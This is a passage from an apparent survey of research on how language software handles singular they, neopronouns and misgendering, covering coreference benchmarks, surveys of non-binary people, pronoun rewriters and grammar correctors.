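For their second dataset, GICoref (Gender Inclusive Coreference), Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents that already contained the pronouns they wanted to study. Some are English Wikipedia articles about people with non-binary identities, including the *hijra* of the Indian subcontinent and the *muxe* of Oaxaca, Mexico. Others come from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, which they used with the writers' permission. The pronouns are 35% *they*, 27% *he*, 20% *she* and 18% neopronouns. Some people in the texts change their name or pronouns partway through.

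The two researchers marked the correct links separately and then settled their differences. Scoring one version against the other gave an F1 of 92%, and most disagreements were oversights, so the texts are clear to careful readers.

The same five systems scored between 32.5% and 34.3%. One, a neural system from Stanford University, scored 34.2%, compared with about 60% on the standard test drawn from OntoNotes. Pronouns may not explain the whole difference, because fan fiction differs from news in other ways.

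Cao and Daumé isolated the problem better with a simpler measurement, counting how often each system recognized a pronoun as a reference to someone, whether or not it then chose the right person. Every system recognized at least 95% of instances of *he* and *she*. The average was about 90% for *they* and about 13% for neopronouns, and two of the five systems never recognized a neopronoun.

GICoref also marks places where a text misgenders someone or *deadnames* a trans person, meaning it uses their former name. It is unclear how to score these. If a character calls Alex *he* to be cruel, a program has to link *he* to Alex to understand the scene, but it should not conclude that *he* is one of Alex's pronouns. Neither the systems nor the usual metrics make this distinction. Cao and Daumé scored the systems both with and without the incorrect references, but there were too few to change the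 results significantly.

### One person or a group

A system that recognizes *they* as a reference may still take it for a plural. Winogender could not test for this error because its sentences contain two individuals and no group. Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, rewrote existing Winograd-style sentences so that one candidate was a group and the other a single person. In one example, the original paramedic and passenger became several paramedics and Riley. The paramedics try to help Riley "even though they knew it was too late", where *they* refers to the paramedics, or "even though they were already dead", where it refers to Riley.

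Baumler and Rudinger's *WinoNB Dataset* has 4,077 sentence templates, of which 3,722 come from WinoBias, according to its documentation. Each template takes 15 names in turn: five given mostly to girls, five mostly to boys and five to both. In another version, the word *someone* replaces the name. A fluent English speaker checked 100 templates and agreed with the intended answer in 96% of them.

These are the shares of pronouns that five systems resolved correctly:

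| System | *They* = a named person | *They* = someone | *They* = a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |

A program that always chose the group would score 0%, 0% and 100%, and the first two systems came close to those scores. The other three did far better with *someone* than with a name. Their errors resemble the judgments of English speakers who accept *someone left their coat* but reject *Alex left their coat*, though the systems' errors probably come from their training data. All five learned coreference from OntoNotes. Baumler and Rudinger checked 100 of its sentences with *they* or *them* and found none in which the pronoun clearly referred to a specific person. The language models BERT and SpanBERT had previously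 been trained on Wikipedia and books, which may have included examples of this use.

BERT scored higher than the others, but it made more mistakes than they did when *they* referred to the group, and in about 5% of the sentences about a named person it linked the pronoun to neither candidate. Results also varied somewhat by type of name. Where the difference was significant, the systems generally failed more often on sentences with boys' names.

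In all these sentences, the ending makes the answer clear. Real text often leaves it open, as in this invented line from a factory's log:

*Alex called the repair team before they restarted the pump.*

In "before they restarted the pump", *they* could mean either Alex or the team. Suppose the factory uses a program to collect each employee's actions for a yearly review. If Alex restarted the pump and prevented a flood, but the program reads *they* as the team, Alex's record leaves this out, which could cost Alex a bonus. If the team restarted the pump too early and caused a flood, but the program reads *they* as Alex, the team's mistake goes in Alex's file. A colleague named Maria who uses *she* faces neither risk, because "before she restarted the pump" can only refer to her. Based on the WinoNB results, older systems would nearly always choose the team, so Alex would be far more likely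 to lose credit than to be wrongly blamed.

A careful writer can avoid the ambiguity by repeating the name. A program should at least be able to leave the question open or look for an answer in the rest of the log. Baumler and Rudinger mention a less hypothetical case, in which software that ranks researchers by how often other texts cite them may miss references that use *they*.

### Repairing Winogender and adding xe

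Neopronouns such as *xe* are never plural, so WinoNB cannot test them. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) added *xe* to the Winogender format after finding several faults in the original.

Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 use subject forms such as *she*, 27 use possessives, and only four use object forms such as *him* or *them*. Researchers had nevertheless treated the results as valid for every pronoun form. Some pairs of templates began differently, and a program could use the difference as a clue. Also, 17% of the templates needed changes to work with *they*, because *he was* has to become *they were*. Comparing *he* with *they* in these templates therefore changes the verb as well as the pronoun.

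WinoPron has 360 templates, 120 for each of the three pronoun forms. The researchers chose verbs that stay the same with every pronoun, such as *had* or *did*, and filled each template with four sets of pronouns to make 1,440 sentences. In one sentence, a counselor informs a patient that "xyr qualifications were in psychology", while the paired sentence ends with a statement about "xyr insurance". An independent annotator found every sentence grammatical and judged that 98.2% of them made clear whom the pronoun referred to.

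All nine systems that Gautam and colleagues tested did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender, by about 10 F1 points on average. The table gives F1 scores for four of them, which show how much the results depend on the type of system. Guessing would score about 50. LingMess and CAW-coref are dedicated coreference systems from 2023, SpanBERT-large is a language model with additional training for coreference, and FLAN-T5-xl is a language model that follows written instructions.

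| Pronoun | LingMess | CAW-coref | SpanBERT-large | FLAN-T5-xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 79.2 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| she | 76.3 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| they | 67.5 | 63.7 | 68.9 | 88.6 |
| xe | 8.5 | 38.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 |

LingMess almost never linked *xe* to anyone (4.4% recall), though the few links it made were correct (100% precision). WinoPron also has simpler sentences that mention only one person. Even in these, LingMess linked *xe* to that person 1.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for *he*.

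FLAN-T5-xl did about equally well with all four pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest that its training on instructions for coreference tasks helped it generalize to new pronouns. Despite the similar averages, it resolved all four pronouns correctly in only 55.3% of the templates, and it got both endings of a pair right in 51.4% of cases. All the systems had more trouble with object forms such as *them* and *xem* than with the other forms.

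Results for *they* also depend on who else is in the sentence. The smaller version of SpanBERT scored 61.2 for *they* on WinoPron but resolved only 6.7% of the WinoNB cases with a named person. WinoPron sentences mention two individuals and no group, so a system that tends to treat *they* as plural has no group to link it to.

Gautam and colleagues also measured bias by looking for pairs of sentences that a system resolved correctly with one pronoun and incorrectly with another. This rules out cases where the system could not do the task, and it doesn't require placing pronouns on a scale from *he* to *she*. SpanBERT-large linked *her*, *their* and *xyr* to a baker too readily, but it did not link *his* to one too rarely. Hard debiasing uses a single *he*–*she* direction, which cannot represent this combination.

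Work on pronouns other than *he*, *she* and *they* is still rare. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of studies on language software and LGBTQ people, names only two papers that consider neopronouns in its overview of coreference research, one by Cao and Daumé and one by Gautam's group. Outside English, *Transforming Dutch* (2024) examines non-binary pronouns in Dutch coreference systems.

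### Dedicated systems and language models

Current language models are much better at recognizing singular *they* than the systems of 2022. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 set-ups of language models to decide whether *they* in each of 174 Reddit comments referred to a group, to no particular person (as in *any expert worth their salt*) or to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The majority vote of 48 people with some background in English or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person scored higher than Kimi K3.

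Kimi K3 was significantly less accurate when *they* meant a specific person than when it meant a group, while people showed little or no difference. But the model did no worse on specific people than the average of the 20 annotators whom Hartmann selected for their performance. The specific-person cases also include people whose gender the writer did not know, so the result does not measure accuracy on non-binary people alone.

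Hartmann left out truly ambiguous comments, which would have excluded the log entry about Alex and the pump. In an earlier study that Hartmann describes, language models could recognize an ambiguous pronoun when asked whether it was ambiguous, but when asked whom it referred to, they answered without first checking whether the text supported an answer. Tests with distractors, in which a second person has a different pronoun, raise further difficulties.

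Dedicated systems are still useful because they need little computing time and are accurate on general text. Hartmann reports that they clearly beat language models in a 2025 competition on coreference in many languages. One team needed 16 minutes to process its data with a traditional system and about a day and a half with a language model. Speed matters when indexing millions of documents for a search engine or extracting facts about people from an archive. A language model's success with *xe* does not help if a system like LingMess builds the index. Adding new pronouns to such systems requires texts in which people have marked the correct links by hand. These texts are scarce, and the widely used OntoNotes contains no suitable examples of singular *they* for a known person.

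## What non-binary people reported, and what Wikipedia and BERT showed

Coreference tests show which pronouns a program misreads, but not which errors matter most to the people affected. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues asked non-binary people about this, then looked for causes of the errors in Wikipedia, GloVe embeddings and the language model BERT.

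### Nineteen people and three kinds of software

Nineteen people answered the survey, which Dev and colleagues sent out through social media and the mailing lists of universities and other organizations. All of them knew something about AI, and most worked as researchers or software engineers. The researchers wanted people who could think of problems without first seeing examples. All but two respondents were white, and 12 lived in the United States. Sixteen used *they*, and one used *xe*. The researchers describe surveying this group mainly as a trial of the questionnaire.

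The respondents read definitions of representational and allocational harm and then tried three programs. One resolved coreference and another was Google Translate. The third performed *named entity recognition*, which means finding the names in a text and labeling each as a person, an organization or something else. Respondents said whether each task could have an undesirable outcome for non-binary people. They also rated the harms from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives) and ranked the three tasks. The averages in this table follow from the published percentages:

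| | Named entity recognition | Coreference resolution | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could think of an undesirable outcome | 16 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Average severity, representational harm | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Average severity, allocational harm | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Ranked worst for representational harm | 4 people | 6 people | 8 people |
| Ranked worst for allocational harm | 6 people | 4 people | 7 people |

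Some non-binary people choose a word from nature or a single letter as their new first name, and software can fail to recognize these names. The program in the survey, for example, did not recognize "A Boyd" as a person. An employer's software with the same fault could discard Boyd's job application for lacking a name.

For coreference, one respondent entered "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team" and then a sentence saying that *they* scored the most goals of any player. The program linked *they* to the team rather than to Alice Smith. Another respondent imagined a program that fills in a lease with *he* or *she* for a tenant who uses *they*. The tenant would have to sign an incorrect document or lose the home.

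In the translation example, a messaging system at a clinic uses masculine forms to translate the words of a non-binary patient who was assigned female at birth. The doctor may then prescribe a drug without first asking about pregnancy.

The failures with Boyd and Alice Smith occurred, and one example is enough to prove that a fault exists, but the lost job, lease and medical question are predictions. Most people who think about a technology for a few minutes can imagine it going wrong, so 16 out of 19 is not an estimate of how often it does. The ranking is also uncertain, because translation came first for allocational harm by a single vote, and even in a random sample, 8 votes out of 19 would be compatible with about 20% to 65% of the population.

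In answers to the open questions, respondents also suggested that grading software could mark singular *they* as an error, and that an insurer's program could reject a claim because the diagnosis did not seem to fit the patient's pronouns. One respondent objected to treating "non-binary" as a distinct third gender, since the term covers many identities. This objection applies to any debiasing method that would give non-binary people a single position next to women and men.

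### A proposed cycle of erasure

Dev and colleagues propose that language software and human writers reinforce each other's omissions in four steps:

1. Developers train software on text that mostly assumes two genders, and its output repeats the misgendering and erasure in that text.
2. People treat the output as a source of truth.
3. Authors adopt these ideas and portray non-binary characters as stereotypes or leave them out, while other language models learn the same ideas.
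4. The resulting text makes the erasure worse, and the cycle continues.

Their measurements support only the first step. Non-binary pronouns are scarce in Wikipedia, and models trained on such text represent them badly. They cite other research for the second and third steps, and the fourth is an inference from the other three. They did not test whether software had changed any reader's beliefs or any author's characters. There must also be other influences, because this cycle alone would make non-binary people ever less visible in writing, yet singular *they* for a known person has become common enough for dictionaries to list it.

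### Pronouns in Wikipedia and GloVe

The researchers counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which had 4.5 billion tokens. They also trained GloVe embeddings on Wikipedia and listed the words closest to each pronoun:

| Pronoun | Occurrences | Five nearest words in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | his, man, himself, went, him |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself, hers, life |
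| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but, while, being |
| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf, tl, py |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo, lvovic, kan |

*Xe* made up about one token in a million, and most instances were the name of an organization rather than the neopronoun. Most instances of *ze* were a Polish word. *Ey* appeared 2,900 times, in one case as a diphthong in an article on Faroese. *They* was about as frequent as *she*, but was often plural.

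An embedding reflects only the contexts in its training text, so the vector for *xe* represents abbreviations rather than a pronoun like *he*. *Nonbinary* also had few useful connections. Its cosine similarity with *doctor* was 0.04, compared with 0.81 for *man* and 0.79 for *woman*. The embedding hardly connected non-binary people with occupations, so the occupational stereotypes that dominated earlier research were largely missing for them.

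Dev and colleagues also report that words for non-binary people had more negative associations. They used the Word Embedding Association Test with pleasant words such as *joy* and unpleasant ones such as *agony*. The score was 0.92 when they compared all their binary words and pronouns with all the non-binary ones, but only 0.2 for the pronouns alone. They also note that *genderfluid* was close to *fasiq*, an Arabic word for a person of corrupt morals. But the ten words nearest to *genderfluid* also included *supercouple* and *montserratian*, and *agender* was close to *farmgirl*. Vectors for rare words are partly arbitrary, so some of the insulting neighbors may be accidents.

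In another experiment, researchers tried to extend the gender direction that Bolukbasi's group had computed from words such as *she* and *he*. The researchers computed one set of principal components from binary words, another from pronouns such as *they* and *xe*, and a third from both lists together. The cosine distance from the combined result was 1.48 for the binary words and 1.93 for the non-binary pronouns. They concluded that the combined result mostly reflected binary gender.

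If these distances compare single components, they support the opposite conclusion. A distance of 1.93 means a cosine of −0.93, so the two components lie on almost the same line but point in opposite directions. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the combined component would nearly match the non-binary one. Dev and colleagues suspect that the combined result captures how common a word is more than its gender. That would explain the match, because *they* is very common and *xe* is very rare.

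### BERT and a pronoun the text has already given

BERT can predict a hidden word from the words around it. The researchers used this to test whether it would keep using a pronoun that had already appeared in the text. In one example, BERT filled in the blank in "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick." They repeated such sentences with 919 names that are common to both women and men or only weakly linked to either, and counted how often BERT gave the matching pronoun the highest probability.

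BERT's accuracy was 0.861 for *he*, 0.785 for *she*, 0.521 for *they*, and zero for both *xe* and *ze*. It often failed to predict *they* even though *their* had appeared a few words earlier.

The score for *they* is probably too low. Seven of the 20 listed sentence templates have a singular verb after the blank, such as *was*, *is* or *eats*. *They was feeling sick* is ungrammatical in standard English, so a model may choose another word because of the grammar. BERT would have scored 0.65 if it had chosen *they* in every template except those seven. Dev and colleagues attribute the zeros to BERT's vocabulary, which includes neither *xe* nor *ze* as a whole word.

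These results are out of date. GloVe was released in 2014 and BERT in 2018, and later language models are much better at reusing a pronoun they have been given.

### Five requirements for handling pronouns

Adding *xe* and *ze* to a program's vocabulary would help the people who use them, but no fixed list can be complete. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy, 2022) describes pronouns that people form from nouns (*vamp/vampself*), from their own names, or from numbers and emojis. Some people want each speaker to refer to them with that speaker's own pronouns.

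To find out whether such forms occur in ordinary conversation, the researchers searched 127 million lines of Reddit posts from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in *-self* or *-selves*. After they removed the common ones, 9,075 different words remained. *Themself* appeared 24,697 times and *xemself* 24 times, but most words appeared only once. Many were not pronouns at all, such as the Buddhist term *non-self*, and some posts mentioned neopronouns only to mock them. The search shows that people write these forms, but not how many people use them for themselves.

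Based on their observations, their own experience and informal conversations, Lauscher and colleagues wrote five requirements for language software. They then asked 39 adults, most of them non-binary, to rate each one from 1 (I don't agree) to 5 (I absolutely agree):

| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Do not assume a person's identity or pronouns, for example from a name | 4.38 |
| Handle existing pronouns, including neopronouns | 4.62 |
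| Handle pronouns that nobody had used when the system was built | 4.38 |
| Allow for several sets of pronouns and for changes, even within one text | 4.46 |
| Let people state their own pronouns | 4.62 |

An earlier round with 149 people showed the same trends. The respondents came through LGBTQ networks, so they were probably more interested in pronouns than most people, including most non-binary people. They could add comments, but they were rating a list the researchers had already written. Their answers therefore show that the five requirements are acceptable to people like them, but not that these are the most important ones.

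Sorting pronouns into *he*, *she* and "other" would give every new pronoun a category, but it would still build in assumptions about identity. A more radical method replaces every pronoun with a placeholder, so that a program cannot treat *xe* differently from *he*. Lauscher and colleagues tried this with a coreference system on OntoNotes. Its average F1 was 80.6 on the original text, 59.4 when only the test data had placeholders, and 76.4 when the training data had them too.

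A loss of about four points is small, especially since the placeholders also replaced *I* and *you*. But the placeholders also remove useful information. If Alex uses *xe* and Maria uses *she*, a reader can use the pronouns to tell who did what, and the placeholder removes that clue. As with concept erasure, a program that writes about Alex still needs the actual word. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a neutral pronoun such as *they* and switching once a person has stated another. They judge that adding pronouns at this late stage is the only one of the four approaches they compared that can meet all five requirements, but their experiment tested only the placeholders.

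### Where people want software to step in

A program given someone's pronouns could also check what others write about that person. For *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) asked 33 adults in the United States whether they would want this. Twenty-seven were non-binary and 14 knew little about language technology, so the group was less specialized than the 2021 group.

Most of the 33 participants had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had experienced it in news articles, biographies or AI-generated text. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, a difference of five or six people. Hossain and colleagues say their sample is too small for statistically significant findings.

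Some respondents argued that correcting pronouns in other people's posts would violate free speech, and some wanted to see the original wording and judge it for themselves. If software silently corrected a hostile post, its author could look like an ally. One suggestion was to correct pronouns in academic citations but not in job applications, where a person may not want an employer to know that they are non-binary.

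Respondents also feared the records that such software would need. A database of names, genders and pronouns could reveal people's identities without their consent or help someone target them. The requirement to let people state their pronouns adds to this risk, because a program has to store what they state. Hossain and colleagues recommend letting people opt in, opt out and change their entry at any time. A small survey is useful for discovering such risks, because a single report is enough reason for a designer to take one seriously. But its results cannot reliably show how many people would accept the risk in return for fewer errors.

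The small surveys by Hossain and colleagues and by Lauscher and colleagues also do not fully confirm each other, because both recruited through Queer in AI, an organization for LGBTQ people in the field. Some people may have answered both.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well software could detect misgendering. They collected 3,790 posts, comments and AI-generated texts about 30 public figures: ten non-binary people, ten trans men and ten trans women. Paid annotators marked which texts misgendered the person. Several programs then tried to do the same, using each person's pronouns and former name. The best, GPT-4, had an F1 of 85.3 on YouTube comments, 62.6 on posts from X and 55.9 on AI-generated text, for which the researchers had requested difficult sentences.

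Of the 1,199 posts from X, 81 contained misgendering. GPT-4 found 61 of them, but it also flagged about 53 posts that contained no misgendering. One of these quoted a sentence about an actor's transition to discuss it. If a platform hid every flagged post, it would hide many legitimate discussions of trans and non-binary people, as some respondents had feared.

Correction looked easier, as annotators judged that GPT-4 removed the misgendering in 97.0% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. In one of its worst edits, it changed *she* to *he* for a missionary born in 1846 because it had been given a living actor's pronouns. Most of these texts were single sentences, and none of the 30 people used neopronouns. GPT-4 is also no longer current, so its scores are weak evidence of what software can do now.

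### Misgendering and mental health

Larger studies of misgendering in daily life offer better evidence on how much it matters. Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, analyzed answers from 1,091 non-binary people. 59% were misgendered every day, and 58% said it made them very or quite upset. Only 13% corrected others most or all of the time, so a lack of complaints does not mean that people don't mind.

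In interviews for *The Default Is Just Going to Be Getting Misgendered*, a study of 29 non-binary adults across the United States, participants described misgendering as one source of stress. Participants interviewed in Botswana for *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone* said that relatives, neighbors and health workers often used the wrong pronouns for them, and some blamed misgendering for their mental health problems.

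People can reliably report that a remark upset them, but it is harder to establish whether repeated misgendering causes lasting anxiety or depression. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, cites a study that associated misgendering with more hostility, guilt and anxiety among transgender people. In the Canadian data, people misgendered weekly or monthly scored about half a point lower on a 0-to-20 anxiety scale than those misgendered daily. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.06 points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

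These are correlations, and they could have several explanations. Misgendering may make people anxious. Anxious people may also notice and remember it more, or avoid correcting others and so hear the wrong pronoun again. A hostile town or workplace could produce both the misgendering and the anxiety. Jacobsen and colleagues found that daily misgendering was more common among people under 25 and people with visible disabilities, who may have other reasons for anxiety. They call for stronger causal analyses. A study that followed the same people over time could at least show whether the misgendering or the anxiety came first.

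It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to software. A wrong pronoun from a parent may hurt more than one from a translation program, because the parent knows the person. But a program can repeat its error in every document it processes, and the person it misgenders may never see the text or have a chance to correct it.

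## Rewriting text with singular they

Lauscher and colleagues suggested that software start with a neutral pronoun and switch once a person has stated another. Two programs from 2021 could already do the first part for English by changing *he* and *she* in existing text to singular *they*. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) describe one in *They, Them, Theirs*, and Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) describe the other in *NeuTral Rewriter*. Both groups saw translation as one possible use. For example, Turkish pronouns do not mark gender, so a program translating them into English often lacks the information to choose between *he* and *she*. With a rewriter, it could also offer a version with *they*.

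### From hand-written rules to a trained model

Each group first wrote a set of rules, which work in four steps:

1. Find *he*, *she* and their other forms. Some have only one replacement, such as *they* for *he* and *them* for *him*.
2. Choose between two replacements where necessary. *Her* becomes *their* in "this is her pen" but *them* in "this pen belongs to her". *His* becomes *their* before a noun and *theirs* on its own.
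3. Repair the verbs. "He grows" becomes "they grow", but a verb with a different subject stays the same.
4. Replace gendered nouns, for example *fireman* with *firefighter*.

Sun and colleagues choose between *their* and *them* by generating every possible version of the sentence and keeping the one that the language model GPT-2 rates most probable. Vanmassenhove and colleagues make this choice with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical role of each word. For the verbs, Sun's group uses a parser, while Vanmassenhove's group uses a free grammar checker. Sun's list of nouns has only about a dozen entries. The longer list in NeuTral Rewriter is optional and has some odd replacements, such as "husband and wife" for "man and wife".

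The rules fail when these tools misread a sentence. Sun's rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser did not connect *dances* with *she*. Vanmassenhove's rules turned "He saw her run fast" into "They saw their run fast".

Both groups then trained a neural model of the kind used for translation, with the original sentences as input and the rules' output as the target, so nobody had to write training examples by hand. Sun and colleagues used 15 million sentences from Wikipedia, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues used 2.26 million from Reddit. Sun's group also included sentences that needed no change, so that the model would learn to leave such sentences alone.

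### Word error rate

Both papers measure success by *word error rate*, which is (S + D + I) / N. S, D and I are the numbers of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the program's output into the correct version, and N is the number of words in the correct version. In Sun and colleagues' example, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", four of the eleven words have to change, so the unchanged sentence has an error rate of 36%. A program that fixes everything except *grows* has an error rate of 9%.

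| Test sentences | Unchanged text | Rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: tweets, Reddit, news, film quotes, jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: WinoBias+ | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

Nearly half of the mistakes by Sun's model involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols. The model often handled grammar better than the rules did, and it got "dance in the dark" right. Vanmassenhove's model made six errors on 500 Reddit sentences, while the rules that produced its training data made 43. A model can make fewer errors than the rules it learned from if their errors are rare and inconsistent, because it then mostly learns the correct pattern. Sun's rules and model both made more mistakes on feminine sentences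 than on masculine ones, partly because it is hard to tell whether *her* should become *them* or *their*.

A low error rate shows only that the output matches a reference text in which everyone is *they*. WinoBias+ adds gender-neutral versions to the WinoBias sentences. In the sentence about the carpenter, the teacher and the cabinets, *they* could mean that the two fix the cabinets together, which the original rules out. The 0.00% error rate does not reflect this new ambiguity.

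### A sentence about two people

The problem is worse when the people in a sentence have different pronouns. Here is what the rules do to "She said her brother gave her his coat and that she is cold":

| Original | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She | Subject | They |
| said | The past tense is the same for *she* and *they* | said |
| her brother | *Her* stands before a noun | their brother |
| gave | The subject is *brother* | gave |
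| her | Object | them |
| his coat | *His* stands before a noun | their coat |
| she is | Subject with a present-tense verb | they are |

Neither group's list of nouns includes *brother*, so the word stays. The result is "They said their brother gave them their coat and that they are cold". This sentence is grammatical, and its error rate is zero when measured against a reference that neutralizes every pronoun.

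But while *his* clearly refers to the brother in the original, in the new sentence he may have lent his own coat or handed his sister hers. It is also unclear whether she is cold, he is, or both are. And if she uses *she* and he uses *he*, the program has misgendered two people whose pronouns were correct in the original.

To avoid ambiguity, Sun and colleagues kept only sentences with feminine or masculine pronouns, not both, and state that their model is unsuitable for text that nobody has checked for mixed pronouns. Some ambiguity remains. "He told the players he was leaving" passes the filter because it has only masculine pronouns, but it becomes "They told the players they were leaving", where the second "they" could refer to the players. Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot rewrite one person's pronouns while leaving another's unchanged, and name this as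 future work.

Suppose a writer mistakenly uses *she* for Alex, who uses *they*, in the sentence "She said her brother gave her his coat and that she is cold". The right correction is "They said their brother gave them his coat and that they are cold", which keeps *his* so that the coat is clearly the brother's. To produce it, a program has to know Alex's pronouns and work out which words refer to Alex, so it needs coreference resolution as well as grammar.

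### Neutral defaults and a person's own pronouns

Some scholars think we should use *they* for everyone. In *Why We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns* (2019), Saguy and Williams argue that a pronoun without gender cannot misgender anyone. They also argue that drawing attention to gender often harms women, citing research in which "Brian" was twice as likely as "Karen" to get a job offer with an identical résumé. The usual alternative, asking everyone to announce their pronouns, can push people to declare a gender before they are ready.

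*He/She/They/Ze* (Dembroff and Wodak, 2018) defends this position philosophically by distinguishing a duty to affirm people's genders from a duty not to deny them. Calling a woman "Professor" does not affirm her gender, but it does not wrong her. Finnish speakers use the same pronoun for women and men without denying anyone's gender. Dembroff and Wodak conclude that pronouns only have to avoid denying a person's gender, and a neutral pronoun can do that for everyone.

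In *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*, Hanna, Stevens and colleagues (2019) object to using *they* for everyone. They argue that gender is an important part of many trans people's identity, and that avoiding it harms them. A trans woman may have struggled for years to get others to recognize her as a woman, and a universal *they* would erase that recognition. Hanna and colleagues also doubt the benefits. Bengali has no gendered pronouns, yet its speakers ask extra questions to find out a person's gender, and women still face contempt for appearing feminine.

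Saguy, Williams and colleagues agree in their reply, *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, that avoiding gender for only some people can be wrong. A gender-nonconforming traveler told them about an airport officer who thanked every other passenger with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "Thank you" to the traveler, who found this stigmatizing. Saguy and colleagues would have the officer say "Thank you" to everyone. They want *they* as a default and a long-term goal, but do not want it to override requests for a specific pronoun. Dembroff and Wodak also concede that calling a trans woman *they* today can imply that she is not really a woman.

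That concession counts against automatic rewriting. The case for a universal *they* depends on everybody using it, but a rewriter changes only the documents it processes. A woman whose reference letter uses *they*, while her colleagues' letters use *he* and *she*, is in much the same position as the traveler at the airport. The rewriter would also misgender some non-binary people, since a quarter of the respondents to the 2025 Gender Census did not choose *they*.

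The objection is much weaker when nobody has told the program a person's pronouns, because any pronoun other than *they* would be a guess. *A Little Word That Means A Lot* (Saguy and Williams, 2022) draws on interviews with 54 activists to distinguish three uses of singular *they*: as a non-binary person's own pronoun, as a pronoun for everyone, and as a pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown. Saguy and Williams disagree with Hanna's group only about using it for everyone.

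Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They define misgendering to include using neutral language for a person whose gendered pronouns the system already has. In their tests of meeting summaries, they count wrong genders ("gender mistakes") separately from added ones ("gender assumptions"). The approach Lauscher and colleagues suggest would avoid both, but the 2021 rewriters cannot follow it because they cannot take in information about who uses which pronouns.

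### Grammar correctors that reject singular they

Rewritten text raises fewer of these problems when it is used only to train other software, because it then makes no claim about a real person. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) used such text to make a grammar corrector more gender-inclusive. All three worked at Grammarly, which makes writing software.

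Researchers took 195 sentences with grammatical errors from a standard test and replaced *he* and *she* with singular *they*. Three grammar correctors scored between 6.2 and 9.5 points lower on the new versions. The scores were measured in F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, so unnecessary corrections lower the score more than missed errors do. Swapping masculine and feminine words in a larger set of sentences changed the scores by less than one point.

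Some of the unnecessary corrections misgendered people or treated one person as a group. Typical examples from Lund and colleagues are changing "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number" and "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". These correctors rejected singular *they* in practice, much as Cao and Daumé's hypothetical grammar checker rejects *hir*.

Lund and colleagues suspected that the correctors had seen too few examples of singular *they* compared with the plural. Adding sentences with *they* would not help if readers could take the pronoun as plural, which is one reason Lund and colleagues did not use the 2021 methods. Instead, they ran a coreference program on sentences with *he* or *she* and replaced the pronoun only if the program linked it to a singular noun or name. They also kept gendered nouns, because the corrector seemed especially likely to reject *they*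 in sentences with them.

A corrector learns from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, so Lund and colleagues had to make the same replacements in both sentences of each pair. Otherwise, the corrector could have learned to change pronouns when correcting grammar. They added 50,000 new pairs to 2.2 million ordinary ones and retrained GECToR, one of the three correctors. The gap in scores between the original sentences and those with *they* was 1.4 points, compared with 5.9 after the same training without the new pairs. A linguist found 8 sentences in which the corrector made singular *they* plural, replaced it with a gendered pronoun or changed *themself* to *themselves*, down from 32. Scores on the full standard test barely changed.

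Adding about 2% more training data therefore removed most of the problem, at least on this test. But the test sentences were made with the same replacement method as the new training data, and natural writing about people who use *they* may be more varied. Lund and colleagues also warn against running their method directly on users' text, where it could misgender people.

### Neutral text for language models

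In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether training on gender-neutral text reduces stereotypes in language models. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with parts such as *-man* and *-girl*, and found 44,004 instances of *spokesman* but only 14,044 of *spokeswoman*. Their final list pairs 692 gendered terms with neutral alternatives. They used it to replace gendered terms in a small collection of news, Wikipedia and other web text, changed the pronouns with NeuTral Rewriter, and fine-tuned three fairly small models on the result.

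The table shows two measures before training and after three passes through the text. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the more stereotyped option, so 50 is ideal. For RedditBias, a negative value indicates stereotyping.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after | RedditBias, before | RedditBias, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
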